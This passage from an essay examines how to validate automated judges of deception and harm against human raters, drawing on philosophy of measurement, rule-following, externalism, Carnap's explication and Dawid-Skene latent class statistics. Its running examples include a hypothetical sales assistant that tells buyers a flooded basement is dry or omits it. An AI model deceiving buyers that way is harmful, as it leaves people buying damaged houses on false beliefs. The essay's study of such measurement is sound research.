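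Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about what the ban on hashtags meant. When a tweet said "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check for the symbol, which suited only the second. Because they had agreed on the wording of the criterion, they would have discovered their disagreement only by looking at cases.

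It isn't clear that the change about proper nouns was a correction. The two participants may have realised that their rule was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which sounds more like the second. Raters who have read several hundred transcripts in which assistants fail to mention wet basements might similarly come to regard the omission as ordinary sales talk. The study doesn't show whether participants learned or just got used to the mistakes, because it did not test whether the revised criteria were better than the originals.

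The study was also small and short. Only three participants either returned to the tool for another round or stopped because they were satisfied or tired, and more than half said they would have liked to continue. Shankar and colleagues nevertheless doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that the old ones did not. If they are right, a team might have to revisit its rubric for deception whenever a new model behaves in an unfamiliar way.

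Later researchers have mostly designed tools around this finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which derives scoring criteria by looking for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from the rest. *Evalet* (2025) tested whether revising a judge's criteria corrects its faults. Participants edited the criteria to remove known faults in the judge's evaluations, and the researchers applied the edited criteria to fresh outputs where those faults had appeared. They did this three times for each output because the judge's answers varied. But one of the authors had picked out the faults, so the test relies on that person's judgment about what needed correcting.

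Standards can also shift unintentionally. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked researchers in two waves to rate ideas for new studies. To test whether AI-generated ideas had really improved, the study subtracted the change in each participant's average rating of a set of control ideas from that participant's later ratings of the AI ideas. If someone's average for the control ideas fell from 6 to 5, an AI idea rated 6 in the second wave would count as a 7.

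A deception team could do the same by including a fixed set of transcripts in every round. Ratings of these transcripts would show how far the raters' standard had moved, but not whether it had improved. The adjustment converts new ratings to the old standard, which is right for comparing two versions of an assistant. But if the raters had learned something between rounds, the team should relabel the earlier transcripts instead.

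### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers had described this movement between rules and cases before Chang wrote about thermometers. Nelson Goodman argued that rules of inference and the particular inferences we accept justify each other. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. He admitted that this looks circular, but thought the circle was harmless and that no further justification was needed or possible. Stich (1988) quotes the argument at length in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*. John Rawls used a similar method in ethics and named its end point reflective equilibrium.

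The team was following Goodman's method when it amended its rubric for the pirate and gave up its verdict on the brusque assistant. The method resembles thermometry in that both the rules and the verdicts can be revised. But investigators of heat could also observe the mercury, whose behaviour didn't depend on their theories or sensations. Goodman's method, a simple form of reflective equilibrium, uses only the rules and the verdicts. Rawls's "wide" version adds people's other beliefs, for example about psychology, and experiments could change those.

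Stich objects that people can reach an equilibrium that is plainly bad. Many gamblers think that every throw of the dice without a seven makes a seven more likely on the next. Stich thinks some would accept this principle on reflection, along with the bets that follow from it, and he mentions nineteenth-century logic textbooks that endorsed it. These gamblers' rules and inferences would agree, but few of us would call the inferences justified. Counting only the equilibrium of experts, as Stich and Richard Nisbett once proposed, helps only if we can pick the experts without first knowing whose reasoning is good.

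We know the gamblers were wrong because anyone can throw dice and count the sevens. Interviews with buyers could likewise correct a rater who is wrong about what buyers believe. But if a rater grants that buyers are misled and still answers "not deceptive", we have no comparable test of whether that answer is wrong.

Different people may also reach different equilibria. A standard method for solving equations, which Isaac Newton devised, shows how the starting point can matter even when every step is sound. The method improves a guess $x_n$ by the formula

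$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{f(x_n)}{f'(x_n)}$$

where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. For $f(x) = x^2 - 4$, a first guess of 1 leads to 2.5, then 2.05, and soon to something very close to 2. A first guess of −1 leads just as quickly to −2. Both answers solve the equation, and only the guess determined which one came out.

A team that starts from outright lies might likewise settle on the rule about false statements, while a team that starts from buyers' complaints might settle on the rule about false beliefs. Each rule would fit its own team's verdicts. Writing about ways of reasoning in different cultures, Stich asks why it should reassure us that our practice fits our standards if other people's practice fits theirs equally well. The same question applies to the two teams.

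He thinks we can still assess standards by other things we value, such as happiness, true beliefs or the power to predict and control nature. A buyer deciding whether to skip her own survey has a good reason to prefer the rule about false beliefs. A regulator who must prove each violation may prefer the rule about false statements. I think this is the two teams' best reply, and it gives them a way to choose. But the right rubric would then depend on the purpose, so they would have to stop claiming that either one measures deception for every purpose.

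### Fechner's weights

The case for correcting a starting point would be stronger if it had worked for something in the mind. Luchetti (2024) discusses a promising example in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*. Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century German scientist, wanted to measure how intense a sensation is. He built on Ernst Heinrich Weber's finding that the smallest change a person notices in a stimulus $R$ is a constant fraction of it:

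$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = c$$

If you are holding 100 grams and can just notice an extra 3, you will need an extra 6 when you are holding 200. Fechner made the just noticeable difference his unit of sensation. He assumed that all such units are equal and that we can add them up, and he arrived at the law

$$E = z \log R$$

where $E$ is the intensity of the sensation and $z$ is a constant. Going from 100 grams to 200 then adds as much sensation as going from 200 to 400.

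Fechner had no independent measure of sensation to check this against. Luchetti points out that he also assumed human beings share the same physiology, an assumption critics have mostly overlooked. It allowed him to use himself as the only subject when he compared weights. Repeating the comparisons many times and analysing them statistically dealt with variation in his own judgments, but couldn't show whether other people's senses worked differently.

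In the twentieth century, S. S. Stevens showed that just noticeable differences are not all equal, and psychologists found that Fechner's law holds only for some senses. Luchetti still counts Fechner's scale as a success because it gave precise predictions that other people could test and improve on. The scale is probably the best evidence that a flawed standard built on human judgments can lead to its own correction.

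A majority vote among raters relies on the assumption that they share one concept of deception, much as Fechner assumed that people share a physiology. If five raters do share a concept, their disagreements are errors, and voting will remove many of them. But if three of them count omissions as deception and two don't, the result reflects only the larger group's concept. A team could reasonably assume a shared concept to get started, as Fechner did with physiology, but Luchetti warns that such an assumption is hard to justify once the purpose is to find differences between people.

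He also doubts that the rest of psychology can repeat Fechner's success. Fechner had weights, which anyone could put on a scale, and a regular relation between the weights and what people felt. Most psychological measurement depends on language, and different people (or the same person on different days) can understand the same questionnaire item differently. A team measuring deception has a similar problem, because its raters can all read the same transcript but nobody knows how to double the deception in it as they could double a weight.

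Kellen, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists have failed to acknowledge the coordination problem. They argue from the history of thermometry that empirical methods alone can't determine the function that connects a theoretical concept with observations.

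This matters whenever a judge gives scores instead of labels. Suppose that after an update, one assistant's answer goes from a deceptiveness score of 2 to 4, and another's goes from 6 to 7. The first assistant got worse by more if each point on the scale represents the same amount of deceptiveness. If deceptiveness grows with the square of the score, the increases are 12 and 13, so the second assistant got worse by more. Both versions of the scale put every transcript in the same order, so raters who only rank transcripts could never tell us which one to use. We could define the steps as equal, but we wouldn't learn anything about deception by doing so.

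### What convergence would look like for harm

Chang doesn't think improvements in thermometry show that we are getting closer to the truth, because nobody can directly compare a thermometer's reading with the true temperature. Isaac accepts Chang's history but rejects this conclusion. He thinks that if methods based on different theories give the same number, and repeated measurements agree more and more precisely, we have found a fixed point in the world.

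His main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jostling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan, for whom the jostling was only a nuisance, got a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops. Millikan had the constant to four significant figures by 1911, and physicists had it to at least nine by 2014. No convention could have produced this agreement and precision if the quantity itself were unstable.

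Isaac deliberately excludes measurements that only sort things into categories or put them in order. Scientists can restore agreement about a category by moving its boundary, as the debate over whether Pluto is a planet shows, but they can't make 250 and 254 closer together. "Deceptive" and "not deceptive" are categories, so his argument doesn't support a label that everyone has come to agree on. Reporting a rate doesn't avoid the problem, because if a team stops counting omissions, its deception rate may fall from 30% to 12% even though the assistants behave as before.

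Some kinds of harm can be measured in the way Isaac's argument requires. Suppose researchers want to know the dose of a painkiller at which one child in ten suffers liver damage. They might estimate it from hospital records, from blood tests after accidental overdoses and from a model of how the liver breaks the drug down. If the three estimates differed widely at first but converged as each method improved, Isaac's argument would apply, and a judge's scores for dangerous advice could be checked against the estimates as well as the raters. The estimates could also show that some answers the researchers first felt were reckless are actually safe.

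A team could measure how humiliating a joke is by how much its targets would pay to stop someone from repeating it, how long they avoid the person who told it, and how upset they say they are a week later. We don't know whether these measures would agree. If jokes were spaced the same way on all three, that would be some evidence that the measures reflect a single quantity. Otherwise, the sensible correction would be to stop giving humiliation a single score.

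Even if both programmes succeeded, combining the two harms into a judge's single overall score would still require knowing how much humiliation is as bad as a given risk of liver damage. Measuring either harm more precisely won't answer that.

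## The view that use or definition fixes the concept

A company could specify in its policy how much humiliation is as bad as a given risk of liver damage, or it could rely on how people ordinarily use the word "harm". Either way, what counts as harmful would not depend on a researcher's intuition or an experiment. Several accounts of meaning share this feature. They differ on whether shared use, the world, experts or an explicit decision makes a label correct, and therefore on what a panel of raters is useful for.

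### Agreement in judgements

In section 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that people who communicate in a language must agree in judgements as well as in definitions. Two raters who both define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief still have different concepts if one applies the word to assistants that lie about basements and the other applies it to assistants that praise kitchens. Wittgenstein compared this to measuring. If a team got a different length every time it measured the same table, we would doubt that it was measuring anything.

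Malcolm (1989), in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, takes Wittgenstein to mean that there could be no rules without overwhelming agreement about how to follow them. Wittgenstein thought it was of the greatest importance that people hardly ever quarrel over whether two objects are the same colour. If they quarrelled constantly, there would be a "confusion of tongues" and no language. But people don't normally check that others agree before they follow a rule. A driver who comes to a signpost doesn't stop other motorists to ask which way it points, although signposts would be useless if drivers read them differently.

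Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on Wittgenstein, reject this reading and hold that only the rule determines what accords with it. Someone trying to follow the rule "add 2" who doesn't write 1002 after 1000 has broken the rule, whatever other people write. Without agreement there would be no common concept of addition, but one person alone could still follow a rule. Malcolm replies that people have to produce a rule's applications, and that people with the same training could produce different ones.

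For a researcher with a panel, this dispute matters less than one might expect, because neither side thinks a majority vote makes a label correct. Baker and Hacker explicitly reject that idea, and Malcolm treats agreement as a condition for having correct labels, not as a way of choosing them. Neither view therefore supports turning a three-to-two vote into a gold label.

On Malcolm's reading, a panel is more useful for finding out whether people share the concept. If raters agree without discussion about an assistant that calls a flooded basement dry, they probably share it. Occasional disagreement, as over the house transcript, doesn't undermine that conclusion. But the two experts in Alnasser and colleagues' study disagreed about almost a third of the replies they both labelled, far more often than people disagree about colours.

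### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

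Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic doesn't doubt your memory or your arithmetic, and he grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. If you answer that you learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, he can ask the same question about "counting".

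Labelled transcripts raise the same problem. If a rater has seen only outright lies and full disclosures, her labels fit both the rule about false statements and the rule about false beliefs. If none of the conversations was about a basement, her labels also fit the arbitrary rule that an answer is deceptive when it leaves the buyer with a false belief about anything except a basement. All three rules give the same labels until she reaches the house transcript.

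Asking the rater which rule she had in mind, or writing a more detailed rubric, is usually good enough in practice. But a rubric uses more words, which people have also used only finitely many times. Two EvalGen users had a mild version of the problem when they agreed to ban hashtags but disagreed about what the ban covered.

If what raters mean by "deceptive" depends on how they would label new cases, then no rater whose mistakes are consistent can be making a conceptual error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this problem with Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If he means whatever function his answers follow, then by "+" he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. In the same way, a rater who would never count an omission as deceptive would simply mean "states something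 false" by the word, so her labels would not show a conceptual error.

Kripke's Wittgenstein, whose argument Kripke presents without endorsing, concedes to the sceptic that no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "plus". He asks instead when we are entitled to say that Jones means addition. He says we are if Jones's answers agree with ours in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and his mistakes are not bizarre. Other people in a community can correct Jones, but someone who has lived alone on an island since birth has nobody to compare himself with, so whatever seems right to him is right.

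This is a natural defence of checking a judge against raters. If a model's labels agree with ours often enough, we may treat "deceptive" in its output as meaning what we mean, and no deeper check is needed. But the condition about bizarre mistakes requires more than a high kappa. Suppose two judges label the same transcripts, and each misses six deceptive ones and gets everything else right, so their kappas are identical. The first misses six subtle omissions, while the second misses six cases in which the assistant told the buyer that a flooded basement was dry, despite having the inspection report. We would say that the first judge detects deception but has a blind spot, but we would doubt that the second was detecting deception.

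### When everyone gets it wrong

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objects that the community is no better off than the man on the island. If whatever seems right to him is right, then whatever seems right to the community is right too. Like the man, a community has used its words only finitely many times, so the sceptic can ask whether it means plus or quus. Wright (1984) accepts that communal practice can support a "thinner" notion of correct use, but holds that a community has no more claim than a lone speaker to fully objective meaning, which would settle in advance how a word applies to every new case. Lane (2017), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that neither a platonist answer nor an appeal to communal agreement is adequate.

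The objection is less damaging when everyone is wrong about the facts. Suppose a whole town calls the seller's assistant honest because it told everyone their basements were dry. In spring the basements flood, somebody finds the inspection reports, and the town changes its mind. Taking back an accusation or a compliment when new facts come out is part of how people use words like "honest". On the community account, therefore, the town's earlier, unanimous judgement can be wrong.

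This account has more trouble with a community that knows all the facts and still calls only false statements deceptive. It implies that these people are using their own word correctly. This is easier to accept given that a mistaken use can become correct when everyone shares it for long enough. *Intuitions and Semantic Theory* (Jackman, 2005) takes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The name "Madagascar" originally belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island, other people followed him, and nobody now thinks the maps need correcting.

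"Deceptive" could change in the same way if all raters got used to omissions, and the answer in the house transcript might then no longer be deceptive in their sense. Buyers would still end up buying wet houses. I think defenders of the community account have to accept this result, and can't say that the raters have misunderstood their own word. They can still say that the raters' word no longer means what ours does, and that ours refers to something buyers have good reason to care about.

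### Water and arthritis

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued in the 1970s that what a word refers to can depend on things outside the speaker's head. On this view, called externalism, a unanimous panel can be wrong about what its own word refers to.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical structure, which he called XYZ. Before modern chemistry, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam thought the word already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. If a traveller had brought a bottle of XYZ back to Earth and everyone here had called it water, they would all have been wrong.

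Burge describes a man who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his ankles has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. He was wrong about arthritis, but he was still talking about it, because he meant by the word what other speakers, including doctors, mean by it. Burge then imagines the same man with the same history in a community where "arthritis" also covers pains like the one in his thigh, so that his remark might have been true.

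So all lay raters could be wrong about deception if it has a hidden nature, like water, or if people defer to experts about it, as patients defer to doctors. Jackman considers the same two possibilities for words such as "reference" and "justice". He finds it much harder to imagine a Twin Earth for justice than for water. Everyone there would have to think and react exactly as we do while justice was something different. A Twin Earth for deception is at least as hard to imagine. If assistants in two towns left out the same facts, buyers formed the same false beliefs and got equally angry, and everyone had the same intentions, I can't see what could make the omissions deceptive in one town and not in the other.

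Putnam extended his argument to ordinary words. He imagined discovering that pencils are organisms and that paediatricians are Martian spies. Jackman notes that people usually find these cases less persuasive. Competent speakers can tell without scientific investigation that a white coat is a superficial feature of a paediatrician and a medical degree is a more essential one. They can probably make the same distinction for deception.

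Raters might more plausibly defer to experts, since fraud lawyers, psychologists and philosophers all know a good deal about deception. But Burge's patient gave way when his doctor corrected him, and a rater might not. If a lawyer told her that the assistant's silence was not fraud, she could reply that plenty of deceptive things are legal. A team could test this by having a panel of raters label the house transcript, showing them a standard definition and its source, and seeing who changes their label because they think the source knows better. If hardly anyone does, the raters are not treating anybody as an authority on the word.

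Harm is a mixed case. People defer to pharmacologists about which doses are dangerous, but nobody has comparable authority over whether a humiliating joke is harmful, though its target may know best how much it hurt. For centuries people whitened their faces with lead, and a panel of them would have called advice to do so harmless. We don't need externalism to explain their mistake, because they knew what harm was but didn't know what lead does to the body.

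Jackman concludes that when a word has no experts and the thing it names has no hidden nature, people's judgements about cases help determine what the word means. A judgement can still be wrong if it conflicts with a more central group of judgements by the same people. He also points out that externalist accounts typically allow most of our theories about a thing to be false, but don't allow us to misapply its name most of the time. Raters could therefore all be wrong about the house transcript, but people in general could hardly be wrong about most of the things they call deceptive.

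A team could look for this kind of conflict by rewriting the house transcript with a human estate agent in place of the assistant. If all five raters called the agent deceptive and the assistant not deceptive, and none could name a difference they would stand by, their unanimous label for the assistant would be in doubt. If they instead pointed out that the agent had a motive, their judgements would be consistent. If two raters each judged consistently and still disagreed, Jackman would say that they may mean different things by "deceptive".

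### Definition by decision

Some questions about measurement seem to have no answer until somebody makes a decision. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, gives an example from Hans Reichenbach. To compare the lengths of two distant objects, we carry a measuring rod from one to the other and assume that the rod keeps its length. Reichenbach thought no experiment could verify this assumption, because a force that distorted everything equally would be undetectable. He concluded that the assumption is neither true nor false, but a rule for using the words "equal in length", which he called a coordinative definition. Ernst Mach had similarly said that there is no fact about which thermometer fluid expands most evenly until someone chooses a standard fluid.

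A harm policy can work in the same way. A company with a health chatbot could publish a policy that counts an answer as harmful if following it would probably cause physical injury, or if it reveals a private person's address or medical history. The policy would give researchers a standard, as the written refund rules did in KnownLieBench, so five raters who all see no harm in giving out a stranger's address would be wrong under the policy. The company could also decide that revealing one address counts as much as one minor injury. That decision would give its overall score a meaning that no experiment could supply.

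Defining harm as whatever the company's judge flags would be worse. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining length by the operation that measures it, so that measuring with a ruler and timing a pulse of light would strictly give two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". One problem Tal lists with this approach is that it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Likewise, if the judge's flags defined harm, the judge could never be wrong about it, whereas a judge that applies a policy can be wrong because the policy is separate from the judge.

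Reichenbach called his rule arbitrary, but Tal describes later work disputing that scientists choose standards arbitrarily. Experiments like Regnault's guided the choice of air as the standard for thermometers. Scientists also try to keep new standards compatible with old ones. For example, they designed the atomic timescale now used worldwide to fit earlier astronomical timescales. A company that adds humiliation to its policy could similarly label a sample of answers under both the old and new versions. If the reported harm rate rose from 4% to 7%, readers could then see how much of the increase came from the new clause.

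Tal adds a complication from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who argues that whether a well-being questionnaire measures the right thing is partly an ethical question. The same is surely true of harm, because leaving humiliation out of a policy affects the people who are humiliated. That makes the choice more than a convention, unlike the choice between inches and centimetres.

### Carnap's four criteria

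Rudolf Carnap offered a way to assess such decisions. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. His example was the word "fish", which people once applied to whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales because they found that they could make many more generalizations about the animals it covered. They had not discovered that everyone was wrong about the everyday word.

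Carnap said that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. It is similar if people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. A fruitful concept supports many general statements, such as laws. Simplicity matters least, and mainly helps to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other three criteria.

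The company's policy is fairly exact. It is probably fruitful for injuries, because pharmacologists know a lot about how injury depends on dose and age. It is somewhat less similar to what people mean by harm because it ignores humiliation. Adding a clause about humiliation would make it more similar but less exact, and Carnap gave no formula for weighing similarity against exactness.

Raters can help test both criteria, but each test needs different raters. To test similarity, a team should ask people who have never seen the policy which answers are harmful. To test exactness, it should train people on the policy and check whether they apply it consistently. A team could easily confuse the two tests and be misled. For example, trained raters would agree perfectly when applying a policy that counted every answer over 200 words as harmful, and the team would need untrained raters to discover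 that the policy had nothing to do with harm.

A policy doesn't end all argument either, since people can still dispute whether a panic attack is a physical injury or whether a local councillor is a private person. Courts face such questions constantly, and *Definitions in Legal Discussions* (1998) points out that lawyers who define a word to settle whether a law covers an incident must, in principle, justify the definition. Wittgenstein's remark applies here too, because people who agree on the policy's wording must also mostly agree on how to apply it. Rewording the policy may also change an automated judge's labels even when the meaning stays the same.

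### Has the policy changed the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected to explication in 1963. He thought that offering a scientific replacement to someone who wants to understand an ordinary concept misses the point, like handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

A parent might have the same complaint about the chatbot. She asks the company whether the chatbot harms children, because it made up a cruel rhyme about her daughter that the whole class repeated. The company replies that only 0.3% of the chatbot's answers are harmful, but it counts harm under a policy that excludes the rhyme, so it has changed the subject in the way Jackson warned about.

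Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but inferior to special tools for particular ones. On this view, the parent can go on using "harm" as she always has, while the company uses its own concept to compare this year's chatbot with last year's. A Carnapian can add that her question may have had no exact answer, since ordinary usage doesn't settle how cruel a rhyme has to be before it counts as harm.

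This reply seems right as long as the company is open about the replacement. "0.3% of answers are harmful under our policy, which does not cover humiliation" is useful and not misleading. "Our chatbot is 99.7% harmless" is a claim about harm in the parent's sense, and results under a policy that ignores humiliation can't support it. The reply also gives her grounds to criticise the policy itself. Carnap judged explications by their purpose, and if the purpose is to protect children, a concept that leaves out the rhyme doesn't serve it very well.

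### A unanimous panel against the judge

Suppose five raters read the house transcript and all answer "not deceptive", while the judge answers "deceptive". If agreement with humans is enough, the judge has made a mistake. The accounts above have different implications, and the researcher would look for different evidence under each.

Kripke's community answer comes closest to supporting the panel, but the community is everyone who speaks the language, and five raters are a small sample of it. The researcher should ask several hundred more people. If nearly all of them agree with the five after learning the facts, the judge cannot be right when it disagrees. If they split, the five were unanimous because of who happened to be recruited.

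On Malcolm's reading, the vote on this transcript doesn't decide anything, and the judge's record on other transcripts matters more. If the judge agrees with people on hundreds of easy cases, we should treat its label like a surprising remark from a competent colleague and ask whether there is a reason for it that the raters would accept. They might say they hadn't thought about what the buyer would conclude from a list of good news. If the judge also disagrees with people on easy cases, its labels probably aren't about deception.

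An externalist would look for an expert or a hidden fact. For a medical answer, that could easily show that the judge was right and five raters were wrong, if none of the five had heard that a common painkiller can damage the liver. For the house transcript, the externalist will probably find no one whose verdict the raters would accept over their own. The best remaining test is Jackman's, which checks whether the unanimous label fits the raters' other judgements.

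If a published definition determines the label, the researcher only has to apply it. KnownLieBench's rule excludes omissions without a false claim, so the panel is right and the judge is wrong, though the judge could be right under the traditional definition of deceiving. The panel's unanimity makes no difference under either definition. But if untrained raters kept unanimously rejecting the labels a definition required, Carnap's criterion of similarity would give the team a reason to change the definition, or at least to stop calling what it measures "deception".

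## Can statistics tell the judge's errors from the raters' without an answer key?

When a judge and a panel disagree, a published definition is one way to decide between them. Another is a statistical method that needs no definition or answer key, only the pattern of agreement among several raters.

Statisticians developed methods for separating the two kinds of error largely for medicine, where the same problem arises. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, mention a 1971 study of computer diagnosis of asthma. They point out that treating the physician's diagnosis as correct makes the computer's error rate too high, because the physician's mistakes are counted as the computer's. Automated judges of deception are usually scored against human raters in the same way, so a judge that never made a mistake would score only 90% against a rater who is right 90%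 of the time. Walter and Irwig warn that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right, at least compared with junior students, and that this assumption biases the error rates of everyone else.

### A hidden label and independent mistakes

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true condition. They used a latent class model, which treats the true label as unobserved and infers it. Applied to transcripts, the model makes three assumptions:

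- Every transcript really is either deceptive or honest, which is doubtful for cases on which careful people differ.
- Each rater $j$ calls a deceptive transcript "deceptive" with a fixed probability $s_j$, and an honest one "deceptive" with a fixed probability $f_j$.
- Given the true label, raters make their mistakes independently. If the judge gets a deceptive transcript wrong, a human rater is no more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

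If a share $\pi$ of the transcripts is deceptive, the probability that three raters all answer "deceptive" is

$$\pi\, s_1 s_2 s_3 + (1-\pi)\, f_1 f_2 f_3$$

For a rater who answers "not deceptive", we replace $s_j$ with $1-s_j$ and $f_j$ with $1-f_j$. The aim is to find the values of $\pi$, $s_j$ and $f_j$ that make the observed labels most probable. Dawid and Skene did this with the EM algorithm, a method that alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

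1. Guess the label of every transcript, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater matches them.
3. Use the resulting error rates to compute the probability that each transcript is deceptive.
4. Recompute the error rates. A transcript with a probability of 0.3 now counts as three tenths of a deceptive transcript and seven tenths of an honest one.
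5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rates stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose half the transcripts are deceptive, and the current rates make Rater 1 right 90% of the time and Raters 2 and 3 right 70% of the time. If only Rater 1 calls a transcript deceptive, the probability that it is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.081}{0.130} \approx 0.62$$

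### Accuracy from agreement

It may seem odd that agreement could reveal accuracy, but a simple case shows how. Suppose half the transcripts are deceptive, and each rater is as likely to be wrong about a deceptive transcript as about an honest one. Let $p_j$ be rater $j$'s accuracy. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A_{12} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

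Now let $a_j = 2p_j - 1$. This is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula then becomes

$$2A_{12} - 1 = a_1 a_2$$

Suppose Rater 1 is an automated judge, Raters 2 and 3 are people, and they agree as follows.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
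| Raters 2 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

If we multiply the figures for the two pairs that include the judge and divide by the figure for the other pair, everything cancels except the judge:

$$a_1^2 = \frac{(a_1a_2)(a_1a_3)}{a_2a_3} = \frac{0.64 \times 0.32}{0.32} = 0.64$$

So $a_1$ is 0.8, $a_2$ is 0.8 and $a_3$ is 0.4, which gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. A researcher who had only the judge and Rater 3 would have found a kappa of 0.32, with no way to tell whose errors caused the disagreement. With Rater 2 added, it looks as if Rater 3 made most of the errors. If this method worked in practice, it would be more useful than a test of interchangeability, because it could show that a judge is better than the people it replaces.

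The simplifications aren't essential. Without them, there are seven unknowns: two error rates for each of the three raters, and the share of deceptive transcripts. Three raters can produce eight patterns of labels, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent figures. Pepe and Janes (2007) derive explicit formulas for this case in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*.

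Two raters are not enough on one set of cases, because they supply three figures for five unknowns. Hui and Walter solve this by using two populations, with the condition more common in one than in the other. If each rater's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six figures for six unknowns. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Tine test missed 3.1% of cases. A direct estimate from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture was 3.3%.

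### The mirror image

The equation $a_1^2 = 0.64$ also has the solution $a_1 = -0.8$. Then $a_2$ is −0.8 and $a_3$ is −0.4, and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The judge and Rater 2 would be wrong about nine transcripts in ten, but the raters would agree with one another exactly as often as before.

More transcripts won't help choose between the two. Swapping "deceptive" and "honest" throughout the true labels wouldn't change any agreement figure, because none of the figures depends on those labels.

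Hui and Walter found the same pair of solutions in their model and wrote that researchers must choose between them using "prior knowledge" of the standard test. They assume that the test does better than chance, which seems reasonable for a test that doctors find useful. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, show that a model with $m$ categories has $m!$ equally good solutions, so the four outcomes in Alnasser and colleagues' study of disputed answers could be labeled in 24 ways. One constraint they propose is that, for each true category, a rater is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one.

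Researchers who apply these models to language models add similar assumptions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) names the hidden classes by their agreement with majority votes, which assumes that majorities are usually right (although its measure of uncertainty is the same either way). *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two models, using starting assumptions that favour accurate raters and starting the algorithm from 400 human gold labels. Two raters' labels on a single population aren't enough to determine the raters' error rates, so the results must depend partly on these assumptions or the gold labels.

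The data would fit equally well if raters were usually wrong, so the assumption that they are usually right is a prior intuition. It is a much weaker premise than a verdict on the house transcript, and a team only has to assume that one rater does better than chance. If Rater 3's $a$ is positive, the other two must be positive as well, or the products would have the wrong sign. A team could also read a few transcripts from each class and give the name "deceptive" to the one containing the assistant that knowingly called a flooded basement dry. This relies on an intuition about a case, but hardly anyone would dispute it.

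Someone who thinks experiments need no foundation could interview buyers and call "deceptive" the class that left more of them with false beliefs, but this would still rely on an assumption from outside the data, that deception produces false beliefs. People who think that use fixes the concept have a better answer. If speakers in general can't be wrong about most of the things they call deceptive, then the mirror image, in which the raters are wrong more often than right, isn't a real possibility. This seems right for a broad sample of ordinary conversations, but it doesn't cover factual mistakes or a sample chosen because it is difficult. For example, when people used lead face powder, a panel judging which beauty advice was harmful could easily have been wrong more often than right.

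The weak conclusion of the argument for intuition therefore still holds, because the method needs some outside judgement to get started. But the method doesn't support the strong conclusion, because once the classes have names, the model may give the house transcript a label that goes against the intuition of most of the panel.

### When raters share mistakes

The assumption of independence does more work than the assumption that raters are usually right, and it is much less plausible.

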